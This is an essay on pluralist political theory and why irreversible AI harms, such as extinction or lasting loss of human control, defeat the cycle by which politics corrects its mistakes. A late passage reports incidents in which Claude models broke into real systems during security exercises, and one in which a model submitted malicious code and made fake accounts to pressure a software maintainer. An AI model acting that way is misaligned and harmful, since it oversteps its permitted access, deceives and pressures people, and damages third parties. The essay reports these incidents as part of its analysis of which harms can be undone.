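# Future generations and irreversible AI harms in pluralist politics

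## How pluralist politics is meant to correct its mistakes

Pluralism is the view that public policy results, and should result, from competition and bargaining among many organized groups, such as trade unions, business associations, churches, government agencies and campaign groups. The idea goes back at least to James Madison, who argued in the tenth *Federalist* paper (1787) that a large republic would contain too many interests for one majority to stay together and oppress the rest. American political scientists, including David Truman and Robert Dahl, developed it into a theory in the 1950s. Pluralists expect this process to make mistakes, and they expect the people hurt by a bad decision to come back and change it.

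People who are not yet born cannot come back to contest a decision. Coming back also helps no one if the harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it, or that undoing it would cost too much or take too long to help those who suffered it. Some possible outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI), such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, would combine both problems. A much more ordinary AI decision helps show what pluralist politics loses in such a case.

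Suppose a state legislature lets its welfare agency use an AI system to screen housing benefit claims. Most claimants get their money sooner, and the agency spends less. But the system wrongly rejects some people whose earnings change from month to month, and they fall behind on the rent. They can appeal, talk to a reporter or sue. Tenants' organizations can take up their case, and landlords who are owed rent may do so too. The legislature votes on the agency's budget every year, the software contract comes up for renewal, and elections are held regularly. Each of these is a next round, meaning a later occasion on which people who lost a decision can contest and change it.

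### Small steps

The best-known account of why this can work comes from Charles Lindblom. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. By the textbook method, the administrator would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls, and calculate which one attains the greatest total value. Nobody can do this, and in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) attributed the difficulty to people's limited ability to "grasp, calculate, and remember", the shortage of information, and citizens' disagreement about ends. The US federal budget document alone ran to 2,000 pages at the time.

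Officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, see what happens and pick again. Lindblom called this disjointed incrementalism.

Lindblom's 1959 argument starts from the premise that social scientists, politicians and administrators don't know enough about society "to avoid repeated error in predicting the consequences of policy moves". He gave four reasons why an official who makes small successive changes nevertheless avoids "serious lasting mistakes". First, past steps have taught the official what further steps of the same kind will probably do. A welfare agency that has automated its address and income checks knows something about automating one more check, but very little about replacing every caseworker. Second, no single decision has to settle the problem for good, so the official need not attempt big jumps that would require predictions beyond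 anyone's knowledge. Third, each new step tests the predictions behind the previous one. If the agency forecast that rejections would hold steady and they rise by a third, it finds this out before it extends the system to disability payments. Fourth, the official can often remedy a past error fairly quickly, and more quickly than if policy moved in larger, less frequent steps.

Most of this concerns learning. Only the point about remedy explains why mistakes should not last, since an agency can learn from an error it cannot undo. Lindblom hedged that point with "often" and "fairly", and he treated two ideas as one. Leslie Pal, a scholar of public policy, observed in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) that remedying a decision is different from reversing it. The agency can remedy its wrong rejections by paying the arrears, but to reverse the policy it must switch the system off and rehire the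 caseworkers, which is harder if they have found other jobs.

In a comment printed with Lindblom's 1961 chapter, the Harvard economist Abram Bergson objected that even the most limited government actions tend to have pervasive effects, so an official who considers only marginal changes may not be able to judge the options at all.

### Affected groups as error detectors

Lindblom conceded that officials who drastically simplify a decision will neglect important consequences, but he thought this tolerable so long as somebody else attends to them. In his example, the President and some advisers agree to spend far more on highways for the sake of national defense, less congestion and economic development. They ignore road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, the homes that will be demolished, and much else. When the plan reaches Congress, toll-road authorities and representatives of the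 states raise some of what the planners left out. Other interests emerge while Congress debates the program or when administrators carry it out. Years later, churchmen find that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church. Lindblom wrote that sometimes nobody acts to protect a neglected value until a decade later, when the danger to it becomes clear.

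Lindblom called the process that connects these groups partisan mutual adjustment. Groups that each pursue their own aims coordinate by bargaining, with no central plan. They need not share criteria or even recognize a common problem. They may adjust simply by going about their own business in a world that others have altered, or by holding back from policies that would hurt a group able to retaliate. They may also try to move each other through persuasion, threats and promises, or alliances. Lindblom's example of an exchange of promises is the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, a deal between the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau. According to Pal, the 1959 article already claimed that every important interest has a watchdog.

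Mutual adjustment adds error detection to small steps. The official in the welfare agency does not have to foresee what the software will do to people with irregular earnings, because those people will find out and complain, and tenants' groups will carry the complaint to somebody with a vote on the budget. Nobody needs an overview of the whole. Lindblom also explained why others would listen. On his account, a democracy keeps each group's consent to the system by conceding whatever the group demands in return, and everyone can see when frustration grows intense enough to threaten that consent. He admitted that such demands can become blackmail, as perhaps they had in the fight against desegregation.

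He presented these claims as hypotheses. The one about influence is that mutual adjustment can make any value influential if some group of people considers it important, so a value that no group considers important gains no influence this way.

Later scholars have accepted Lindblom's account of human limits more readily than the strategy he proposed. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that the critique of comprehensive planning had grown stronger since 1959, while disjointed incrementalism as a coherent strategy had almost disappeared. Its parts survive separately, mainly in computer science and operations research: searching close to the present solution, adapting by repeated trials, and spreading a problem over many minds. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, traced how changes in the US Congress in the 1990s made policymaking more partisan and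 helped majority leaders enact their agenda, which disrupted many of the old incremental routines. Lindblom himself came to doubt that the political contest was fair. In a 1979 reply to critics, which Pal discusses, he still held that policies under mutual adjustment were "better described as happening than as decided upon", but he acknowledged that power, and not only consensus, kept issues such as the distribution of income out of the debate.

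### The correction cycle

Small policy changes and watchful groups together form a five-step correction cycle. The list condenses the argument, which Lindblom did not set out in this form. The example of a traffic engineer who introduces one-way streets to deal with congestion is his, but the details below are invented.

1. Harm appears. The city makes three shopping streets one-way, and the shops on one of them lose customers.
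2. Someone traces its cause. The shopkeepers compare their takings and find that the fall began in the week the signs went up. Shops a few streets away, where traffic still runs in both directions, have had no such fall.
3. Those hurt organize. They form an association, collect signatures and pay for a traffic count.
4. They gain leverage. The mayor wants a new parking charge and lacks one vote for it on the council. The councillor for the shopping district will supply that vote if the mayor reopens the question of the street.
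5. The city reverses the policy and its effects. The council votes, a crew takes down the signs over a weekend, and customers drift back.

The cycle works here largely because the street is still there. Even so, the city does not restore everything, and a baker who went bankrupt in the meantime stays bankrupt. The five steps are a little stricter than Lindblom's own view. His churchmen could fight Sunday driving without connecting it to the highway program or changing the roads. People can offset a harm without knowing its source, but they have to identify the source if they want to remove it.

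The decision becomes harder for the shopkeepers to reverse as time passes. Pal's main objection to the idea of easy reversal is path dependency, the tendency of past decisions to narrow later ones. Even a small decision creates its own supporters, in this case commuters who now get home ten minutes sooner, and anyone who wants to reverse it must deal with them. Pal argued that as steps accumulate, it becomes harder to go back, even one step at a time. Lindblom had written in 1979 that "Incremental changes add up", meaning this as a point in favor of small steps, which could get large reforms past a system's resistance. But if small steps can transform a system, a small mistake that is left alone for long enough may also become part of its structure.

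### Why the losers stay in the game

So far the shopkeepers have petitioned and bargained, though they could have torn down the signs. Pluralism depends on people who are, in Pal's words, "prepared to lose one round" because they expect more rounds, so they must have some reason to expect them.

Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, had long worried that majority rule is unstable. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* defines an outcome as unstable when some majority could form to overturn it in a vote. Pluralists like a society whose divisions cut across each other, so that opponents on one question are allies on the next. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, pointed out that these patterns of preference, which pluralists praise for keeping democracies stable, are essentially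 the ones that make majority decisions unstable, so few decisions are safe from being overturned. Miller concluded that this instability of outcomes may help to keep the political system itself stable.

The standard illustration has three people and three alternatives, and *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn, 2015) lists their preferences. These preferences fit the benefit-screening dispute fairly well. Three groups of equal size, any two of which make a majority, could be choosing among three options: the AI system decides claims alone (A), caseworkers decide with its advice (B), or the agency uses no AI (C).

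| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency managers | A | B | C |
| Claimants' allies | B | C | A |
| Budget cutters | C | A | B |

The budget cutters put B last because under it the state would pay for software and staff at the same time. Managers and budget cutters prefer A to B, so A beats B by two groups to one. Managers and claimants' allies prefer B to C, so B beats C. Claimants' allies and budget cutters prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each option loses to another, which social choice theorists call a majority cycle.

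Suppose A is in force, the worst outcome for the claimants' allies. They can join the budget cutters, who also prefer C to A, and vote the system out. C is the managers' worst outcome, but they can win the claimants' allies over to B. B is the budget cutters' worst outcome, and they can offer the managers a return to A. Whichever group has just lost can find a partner and a proposal that would win. No group loses permanently, so each has reason to keep taking part, an expectation that Adam Przeworski later built into a formal model of democracy.

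By contrast, a legislature in which one bloc holds sixty of the hundred seats and its members agree on everything makes perfectly stable decisions, but the other forty members lose every time.

The cycle depends on the exact preferences. If the budget cutters came to dislike A more than B, B would beat both of its rivals and stay in place. Miller claims that pluralist societies tend to produce the shifting pattern, but he says only that the instability "may contribute" to the stability of the system.

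Anthony McGann, also a political scientist, took the idea further and argued that the instability is what protects minorities. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for important changes, and the usual defense of this rule is that it protects minorities from the majority. McGann replied that it protects only minorities who favor the status quo. A minority harmed by the status quo needs to change it, and every extra vote required makes that harder.

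In one of his examples, three of eight voters want policy at point *a*, three at point *b* and two at point *c*, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own point. If five votes are enough to pass a proposal, any outcome can be overturned, and the three clusters have equal bargaining power because any two of them can make a majority. If six votes are needed, the voters at *a* and *b* can settle on a point on the line between them that no later proposal can replace, and the two voters at *c* have no influence. If seven are needed, any existing policy inside the triangle formed by the three points stays in place.

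McGann's general proof follows the same lines. For any voter, take the set of outcomes that the voter could not overturn in alliance with others. Raising the number of votes needed can add outcomes to this set but cannot remove any, so the worst outcome in it either gets worse or stays the same. Simple majority is the lowest threshold that gives consistent answers, because with a lower one two rival proposals could each defeat the other. So a person who did not know in advance which side they would be on, and who wanted the best protection against the worst case, should choose majority rule. A minority can also trade votes on matters it cares little about for support on the one matter it cannot give up. Loosely constrained majorities do not seem to bring chaos in practice either. He cited the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden, whose legislatures work by majority rule with few outside checks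 and which are not notably unstable.

On this argument, majority rule protects the power to undo decisions. It does not stop a majority from hurting someone today, and the low threshold that lets a minority and its allies repeal a policy also lets a temporary majority adopt one. McGann stated that the case for higher thresholds assumes minorities have more to fear from change than from the lack of it. He thought this assumption too strong for most policies, but it looks much more reasonable for a decision that nobody could repeal.

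### What the cycle takes for granted

The correction cycle depends on the losers existing. Lindblom's churchmen could take ten years to react because their churches existed and had members throughout that time. McGann's proof concerns voters who are already present and able to join a coalition. He noted this limit himself, observing that people die and are born over the life of a constitution, and that a demanding voting rule lets today's dominant group protect itself against the next generation's majority.

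The losers must also notice in time. A late complaint is acceptable in the highway story because churches can still work against any damage Sunday driving does. Where each year adds commuters, contracts or buildings that depend on the mistake, a group that takes a decade to notice may find it too hard to reverse.

To get a mistake corrected, the people it affects must hold something that others want. The shopkeepers had a councillor's vote, and the claimants' allies had a third of the legislature. In Pal's reconstruction, mutual adjustment requires a fairly large number of actors who have roughly similar resources and access to the points where decisions happen. People without votes, money or the capacity to cause trouble can't trade their consent for concessions, because nobody has asked for it.

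Correcting a mistake also requires that somebody can restore the earlier state, or something near enough to it. Changes to city streets meet this condition, but trial and error with dangerous technologies may not. Defenders of gradual reform also allow an exception. Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* warns against leaps into the unknown but supports radical action when a large asteroid is about to hit the Earth.

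## Why losers need a next round

Miller's cycling majorities give every losing group some hope of a comeback. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist, asked how strong that hope must be for a loser to prefer waiting to fighting. Accepting defeat is odd, because a government that has just lost an election still commands the army, and a defeated opposition may spend years under decisions it detests. In the first chapter of *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski argued that losers comply when complying serves them better than challenging the result, even if they don't admire democracy. As the political science site Good Authority explained in 2023, this works when the rules are certain but the results are not, so everyone knows there will be another election in a few years but not who will win it.

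### The coin toss

Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) reduces the argument to a case in which a coin toss decides who governs. On heads the incumbents stay, and on tails they leave. The coin need not be fair. Citizens then cannot punish a bad government, politicians gain no votes by behaving well, and the result expresses nobody's will. If the losers still accept the result, it must be largely because they might win a later toss.

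The players divide a pie of size 1 in each round. The winner takes a share x, which is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. The loser then chooses whether to accept this or rebel, and the winner chooses whether to toss the coin again when the term is over. A loser who accepts can expect

D_L = (1 − x) + V_L

where V_L is the present value of all later rounds. R_L stands for what the loser can expect from violent conflict. The loser complies if D_L is greater than R_L. The winner makes a similar comparison, between x plus the value of later rounds and whatever a fight to keep power would bring. If complying pays better for both, each complies so long as the other does, and no outside authority has to make them.

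Suppose, for illustration, that the winner of a fair coin toss gets 0.7 and the loser gets 0.3, and that both players value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now (their discount factor). In each later round, the loser has an even chance of 0.7 or 0.3, which averages 0.5. Later rounds are weighted by 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and these weights add up to 9. The value of later rounds to the loser, V_L, is therefore 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The value of complying, D_L, is 0.3 + 4.5 = 4.8, nearly all of it from later rounds. If rebellion is worth 2, the loser complies. If this toss were the last, complying would be worth only 0.3 and the loser would fight.

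Now suppose that the winner's decision may ruin the loser for good. With probability p, it leaves the loser nothing in any later round. Then

D_L = 0.3 + (1 − p) × 4.5

which falls below 2 once p passes about 0.62. A loser who thinks ruin less likely than that still does better by waiting. The threshold depends on how well the loser could fight. If rebellion is worth 4, compliance stops paying at about 0.18. If it is worth less than 0.3, the loser complies even when ruin is certain.

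The loser's own estimate of p is what matters, and it can be too high or too low. Good Authority describes how a high estimate can spread. If one party tries to overturn an election by force, its rivals may well guess that they would never win again if that party returned to power. They become less willing to accept its victories, which confirms that party's own fears. A loser whose estimate is too low accepts a decision that was worth fighting.

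Przeworski and three colleagues found that real democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They lasted longest when the head of government changed more than once every five years but not more than once every two. Both findings fit the model, since both conditions affect whether today's losers can expect a turn in power. But national income mattered far more. A democracy with an income per head under $1,000 could expect to last about eight years, and at the time of writing no democracy had ever fallen with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. These findings are also correlations, and a party may win two-thirds of the seats because the democracy is already failing.

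The coin toss leaves out collective identity, too. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, named two preconditions for outvoted minorities to accept majority decisions, a calculation of interests and a collective identity, and Przeworski modeled only the first. People may also accept defeat because they regard the winners as their own people, and this could matter a good deal when the question is what the living will do for their descendants.

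### Why winners hold back

Przeworski also considered winners who can rig the coin or choose how much of the pie to take. He showed that they may still restrain themselves if rebellion would do enough damage to both sides. In the example above, a winner who abolished the toss and ruled forever would have to leave the loser slightly more than 0.2 in every round, because 0.2 a round is worth 2 in total, which is what the loser could get by rebelling. The figure would be 0.4 for a stronger loser whose rebellion was worth 4, and zero for a loser who could not rebel.

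Przeworski argues that political rivals take turns in power because nobody can write a contract for every situation. A fixed split that reflected their strength would spare them the uncertainty, but somebody would still have to decide whatever the contract did not cover, a power he calls residual control. A permanent holder of that power could use it to weaken the other side until the contract meant nothing. So the rivals settle what they can specify and take turns deciding the rest. This protects the loser because the next holder can use the same power differently. If one holder uses it to do something nobody can undo, the next holder has less power than the last one had.

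Elections have an advantage over coin tosses because people can learn from the results how strong each side is. Przeworski described voting as "flexing muscles". If everyone is about equally strong, the vote count indicates who would win a war. Losers learn that they would probably be beaten, and winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they grabbed too much or canceled the next election. He found the same idea in the French mathematician Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that majority rule placed authority where the force lay. Przeworski conceded that votes stop measuring force once war depends on professionals and technology, though they still show who would resist and over what.

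People who are not yet born have no place in this arrangement. An election doesn't measure their strength, and R_L is zero as far as anyone now in office is concerned. They may well rebel one day, but against the rulers of their own time, who may have had no part in the decision. Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017) quotes a related point from a 1989 essay by the German social scientist Claus Offe, that we can meet our great-grandchildren at most. The living need not fear sanctions or moral blame from the generations after that.

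Winners will not necessarily be reckless. Many of them care about their children, and some disasters would harm them too. Suppose a winner could raise this round's share from 0.7 to 1 by taking a gamble that might end all later rounds. The winner's own later rounds are worth 4.5, so a selfish winner would refuse the gamble if the chance of disaster were more than one in fifteen. That is some protection, but a one-in-fifteen chance of ending everything is an enormous risk for everyone else. The winner also gives little weight to the distant future. If a round lasts four years, everything more than a century away makes up only about 7 percent of the 4.5. On this calculation, winners also have no reason to avoid causing harms that begin after they die, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store.

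### The West German dispute

In the 1980s, West Germans argued about the limits of majority rule over two issues: nuclear waste and the stationing of new American nuclear missiles, which the Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved in November 1983. Some protesters claimed a right of resistance, or at least of civil disobedience, against decisions that a lawful majority had taken. Guggenberger and Offe (1984) collected essays on the question in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy"). One contributor, the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, pointed out in *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1981) that other systems also use majority rule and that democracies do not use it for every collective decision. If so, it makes sense to ask which decisions it suits.

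Offe's essay in the dispute, on whether majority decisions can confer legitimacy, appeared in English in *Social Research* in 1983. He later reprinted it in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*. According to Chaloupek's (2004) review of that book, Offe argues that a majority can decide legitimately only within a structure that is secure in law and in fact, and that the same majority cannot decide on. Offe thought elites endanger legitimacy when they win power by a majority and then make that power permanent.

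He took a different kind of example from nuclear power and armaments. Andrae quotes his remark that radioactive waste will determine the living conditions of future generations for millennia, "literally as a fact of nature". Offe treated military and arms decisions similarly. A later majority could close every nuclear plant but would still have to guard the waste. On this view, the losing side has less reason to accept such a decision, because no later vote can undo it. Some of those involved went further and held that majority rule does not apply to questions of survival at all.

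The preface to Offe (2003), *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, puts the idea more abstractly. Institutions rest on assumptions about the conditions in which they operate, and if someone shows that an assumption is false, the institution's claim to bind people weakens. As Chaloupek tells it, Offe considered two easy responses. One was to drop the subject, and the other was to expect no more from democracy than party competition and peaceful changes of government, which is close to the position Przeworski would defend in 1999. Offe preferred to keep majority rule but modify it, for instance by strengthening federal procedures and proportional representation, or by letting people decide whether and when a question should come to a vote. Chaloupek found the last of these vague and not very convincing. Offe's proposals also leave open what to do when half the country thinks a question threatens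 its survival and the other half wants to vote on it.

The legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius (1987) took up that problem in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, where he reported two versions of the opposing view. In one, the consensus behind majority rule ends where a minority believes a decision affects its fundamental interests, such as survival, freedom or a livable environment. In the other, people have accepted majority decisions as a way to settle conflicts in normal times, but not when their existence is at stake.

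Zippelius replied that this gets things backwards. A community needs a final authority to keep civil peace. People rarely start a civil war over minor matters, so a binding procedure is most necessary for the questions on which they might. He then asked who shall judge (*Quis judicabit?*). If the majority may not decide, an individual or a minority must, presumably because they claim to understand the matter better. But others can make the same claim for the opposite policy. He thought the result would be either a war of faith or the rule of whichever believers managed to impose their views on everyone else.

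This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to give a veto to people who feel threatened. Both sides in the missile dispute could have claimed one, because supporters of the missiles also thought that peace and freedom were at stake, and refusing the missiles would have had consequences too. Zippelius used the choice of means to secure peace and freedom as his example of a question on which compromise may fail and somebody must decide anyway.

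Zippelius's argument is weaker on why the majority should be the one to do it. Earlier in the same article he conceded that a majority, which may be very thin, is no wiser than the minority it outvotes. He based his hope of reasonable results on a long process of trial and error in which everyone can take part, errors come to light, and decisions can be revised. The minority must have the chance to become the majority later. None of this helps when a decision is irreversible. Civil peace remains as a justification, but he denied that order is enough, since even a regime of concentration camps can keep order.

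Zippelius also argued that if no one can prove superior moral insight, everyone's judgment counts equally, and majority rule comes as near as possible to letting all people govern themselves. This holds for irreversible decisions as well, but only among those who have a vote. A majority of the living may be a small part of the people who will have to guard the waste. Future generations also cannot escape the decision by emigrating, the option he offered to citizens who reject their political system altogether.

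His own theory also contains a limit that he did not apply to the dispute. Majority rule rests on the equal moral standing of each person, so he held that a majority may not abolish human dignity or anyone's continuing, equal right to take part. A decision with a serious chance of killing the population would seem to come close to that limit, however large the majority.

I think both sides are partly right, and their claims are compatible. Offe's side had good grounds to say that losers have less reason to accept a decision that no one can revise. Zippelius had good grounds to say that this doesn't entitle anyone else to decide. A majority may have a weaker claim to decide about nuclear waste than about housing benefit, but still a better claim than any rival. One way to respond without putting a wiser minority in charge is to slow the majority down, as the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli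 later proposed with his delay rules.

### Changing the law and undoing its effects

Participants in the 1980s debate often failed to distinguish decisions that parliament could not take back from decisions with lasting effects. Andrae separated the two in a dissertation on democracy and reversibility. He calls a decision revisable if a later body can change the legal rule, and reversible if someone can undo its consequences. Parliament can quickly repeal a law on nuclear power, but the waste will need proper storage for ten thousand years. A revisable decision is therefore not always reversible, and a formally successful repeal may have no effect.

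Andrae then distinguished strict irreversibility, where some options are gone for good, from factual irreversibility, where a society could go back but the cost deters it. He considered a cost prohibitive only if the whole society would prefer the alternative but is unwilling to pay for it. The demolition of the Palace of the Republic, the former East German parliament building in Berlin, cost more than 100 million euros, and Andrae still counted it as reversible. Undoing a decision also does not have to restore exactly what was there before. If a city pulls down a listed railway station, it cannot get the original back, but it can build a faithful copy that serves people almost as well.

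In the missile case, Parliament could revise its consent, and the United States could remove the missiles, as it did after signing a treaty with the Soviet Union in December 1987. Nobody could have reversed a nuclear war, but the two sides disagreed about whether the missiles made one more or less likely. Offe's example of waste was therefore much clearer than his example of weapons, because the lasting harm from waste follows from the decision itself, while each weapons policy carried a risk of lasting harm to some unknown degree.

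Andrae argued that political decisions tend to be more rational if their consequences have to be reversible, and that reversible majority decisions are of higher democratic quality. To include people who cannot vote, he imagined a ballot of all living and future members of the nation. He also explained why politicians might want irreversible results. A leader may hope to leave a monument, and a government may deliberately limit what successors with other preferences can do. For the second motive, he cited the economists Persson and Svensson, whose examples were Margaret Thatcher's reforms and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments. In Przeworski's terms, the prospect of a next round restrains the winner, so the winner has a motive to prevent that round.

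Hohnerlein (2020), a lawyer, argued in *Recht und demokratische Reversibilität* that one democratic vote does not make a law legitimate unless later majorities can change it. He therefore thought that legal obstacles to change, such as supermajority requirements, treaties and unamendable constitutional clauses, need a special justification. In his view, a democracy has to accept obstacles that arise from a decision's physical and social effects.

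One of his examples comes from the end of the nuclear dispute. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the German parliament sped up the country's exit from nuclear power. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court approved this in principle but found the law partly unconstitutional, because it stopped power companies, without compensation, from generating much of the electricity that a 2002 law had allotted them. The parliament of 2002 had thus made the 2011 parliament's choice more expensive. Hohnerlein thinks this kind of binding needs a democratic justification, whereas he counts nuclear waste among the after-effects that people must live with.

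This distinction makes sense, because every policy has lasting effects, and a parliament that could do nothing lasting could not build a dam or a school. But it works only while later majorities can still make use of their legal powers. If a policy's after-effects kill the citizens or destroy their ability to govern, it does not matter that the law can still be amended. Hohnerlein's scheme has room for an exception, because he lists protecting future majorities' practical capacity to act among the legitimate purposes of entrenched law. But a constitutional ban on a dangerous technology, protected by a supermajority rule, would make the law harder to change so that its effects on the world could remain easier to change. If the ban were a mistake, the minority that McGann describes as harmed by the status quo would have trouble lifting it.

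### Losing the chance to win and losing everything

Writing about the United States, Hillel Levin argues in *Reversibility* (2026) that people give up power only if they believe a loss is both reversible, so that they can win next time, and survivable, so that it will not destroy them or what matters most to them. Regular elections, free speech and fair voting rules make a loss reversible, while rights that hold no matter who is in power, such as freedom of religion, make it survivable.

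The two conditions correspond to different changes in Przeworski's model. A loser whose side can never win again, but who still gets the loser's share, receives 0.3 in this and every later round, which is worth 3. A loser who gets nothing after this round receives 0.3 in total.

| What the loser can expect | Value of complying | If rebellion is worth 2 | If rebellion is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
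| A fair toss in every later round | 4.8 | Complies | Complies |
| 0.3 in every later round, with no chance of winning | 3.0 | Complies | Rebels |
| Nothing in any later round | 0.3 | Rebels | Rebels |

The second row shows that the next round can disappear without causing a revolt. If rebellion is worth only 2, the loser puts up with permanent defeat, because a tolerable share forever is better than a fight. The forty legislators whom a united bloc of sixty always outvotes may be in this position. So even in a peaceful society, the losers may no longer be able to correct mistakes.

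Levin's account of recent American politics suggests that people notice this kind of loss late. He argues that the Supreme Court has concentrated on survivability while weakening the rules that keep defeats reversible. In 2013 it struck down the formula that decided which jurisdictions needed federal approval to change their voting rules, and in 2019 it held that federal courts cannot review the drawing of electoral districts for party advantage. Levin sees little public reaction to either ruling. When the Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, voters mobilized at once, and in 2024 abortion-rights measures won in seven states. The comparison is informal, and abortion differs from electoral law in many other ways, but it bears on the first step of the correction cycle, the appearance of harm. People feel the loss of a right when they need it, but they may not notice that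 they have lost the chance of winning until they have failed several times.

Levin also observes that Americans have usually built safeguards for reversibility after a crisis. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 followed the violence at Selma, and campaign finance reform followed Watergate. This sequence is possible only if society can still pass laws after the crisis.

Losers have the strongest reason to fight in the third row, where they cannot survive the loss, if they see it coming. Human extinction would belong in this row, though the winners would be there too. A permanent loss of human control over AI systems could put people in either of the lower rows. They might be alive and even comfortable but unable to win anything back, or they might be left with nothing.

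The conditions can also fail the other way, when a loss is reversible for a group but not survivable for some of its members. An opposition can win the next election and end a war it opposed, but soldiers who died in the meantime don't benefit. Pluralists usually count groups, which can survive the deaths of many of their members.

The table assumes that the loser can rebel. For people who would gain nothing by rebelling and whose rebellion would threaten nobody now in power, every entry in the last two columns would be "complies".

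## Which AI outcomes cannot be undone

The AI outcomes that people worry about range from a faulty hospital program to the death of everyone, and they stop the correction cycle at different steps. A harm can be physically irreversible, as when someone dies, or economically irreversible, when repair costs too much. These two kinds roughly match Andrae's strict and factual irreversibility. A harm is politically irreversible if a remedy exists, and may even be cheap, but the people who want it cannot get anyone to apply it.

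Railway track width is a mild example of economic irreversibility. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) recounts that Britain settled a dispute between rival widths with the Gauge Act of 1846, and that the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others in the United States. Anybody could still lay track of a different width, but it would not connect with existing lines. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as what data developers train on and whether they publish their models, to constrain later ones in the same way.

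How long a repair takes also matters. Most democracies hold a national election every four or five years, so an adult may vote in twelve to fifteen of them. If a harm takes forty years to repair, the country can recover from it, but for most of the adults who suffered it the harm is permanent. The recovery times in the table are rough judgments, and only the first two rows describe things that have already happened.

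| Outcome | Who is left to object | Their leverage | What people could restore | Recovery time | Where the cycle stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | Users and customers | Lawsuits, purchases, votes | Almost everything except lives | Days to a few years | It usually finishes |
| Published model weights | Everyone, including victims of misuse | Votes and lawsuits | Defenses, but not secrecy | Months or years for defenses, never for the release | Reversal |
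| Mass job loss | Displaced workers | Votes, and strikes while firms need them | Incomes quickly, careers slowly | One election for incomes, decades for careers | Reversal, or leverage if strikes stop working |
| Power that entrenches itself | Nearly the whole population | Little, once rulers can do without them | A great deal, if the rulers fell | Possibly longer than a lifetime | Leverage |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Everyone, perhaps in comfort | Less each year | Much at first, little later | Possibly never | Noticing the harm, then leverage |
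| Sudden loss of control | The survivors | Whatever AI systems still need from people | Unclear | Possibly never | Leverage |
| Extinction | Nobody | None | Nothing | Never | Before anyone can trace the cause |

### Harms that people can repair, at least in part

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a typical product failure. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the checks it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. A hospital can switch off a tool like this in an afternoon, but any deaths it caused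 are permanent, so even the easiest row of the table contains some physical irreversibility.

Fixing a fault does not always change the habits behind it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, describes how the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

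In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a separate exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

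People could correct these failures because they were small. The companies and the software project survived, and investigators could look for causes. The institute replayed its exercise and learned that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But the incidents did not test the whole cycle. The victims never had to organize or bargain, since the testers and developers published the facts themselves. If a developer had kept quiet, the victims would have had to trace the intrusion on their own.

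A developer who publishes a model's weights online cannot recall the copies, whatever a later legislature decides. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that secrecy would not last long, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

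Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded with better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws. This worked because people can repair computers. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose stopping the attacker earlier, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology materials. If the screening fails, no patch can undo the harm to the victims. So published weights can lead to recoverable or unrecoverable harm, depending on how people use them.

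Pluralist politics seems well suited to handling mass job loss, which would leave millions of angry voters. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers displaced by automation, and that American screenwriters had already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. A government that can raise the money can replace lost incomes within one term, but a fifty-five-year-old translator whose trade no longer pays can't recover the years spent learning it.

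*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the harm further, to people who cannot afford what they need to survive. Most of the protection on that pathway has to come later in the chain, from how society absorbs AI and meets people's basic needs. Developing countries have a similar worry, that they may never catch up, according to Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026. He said this in a UN News interview that Global Issues republished as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

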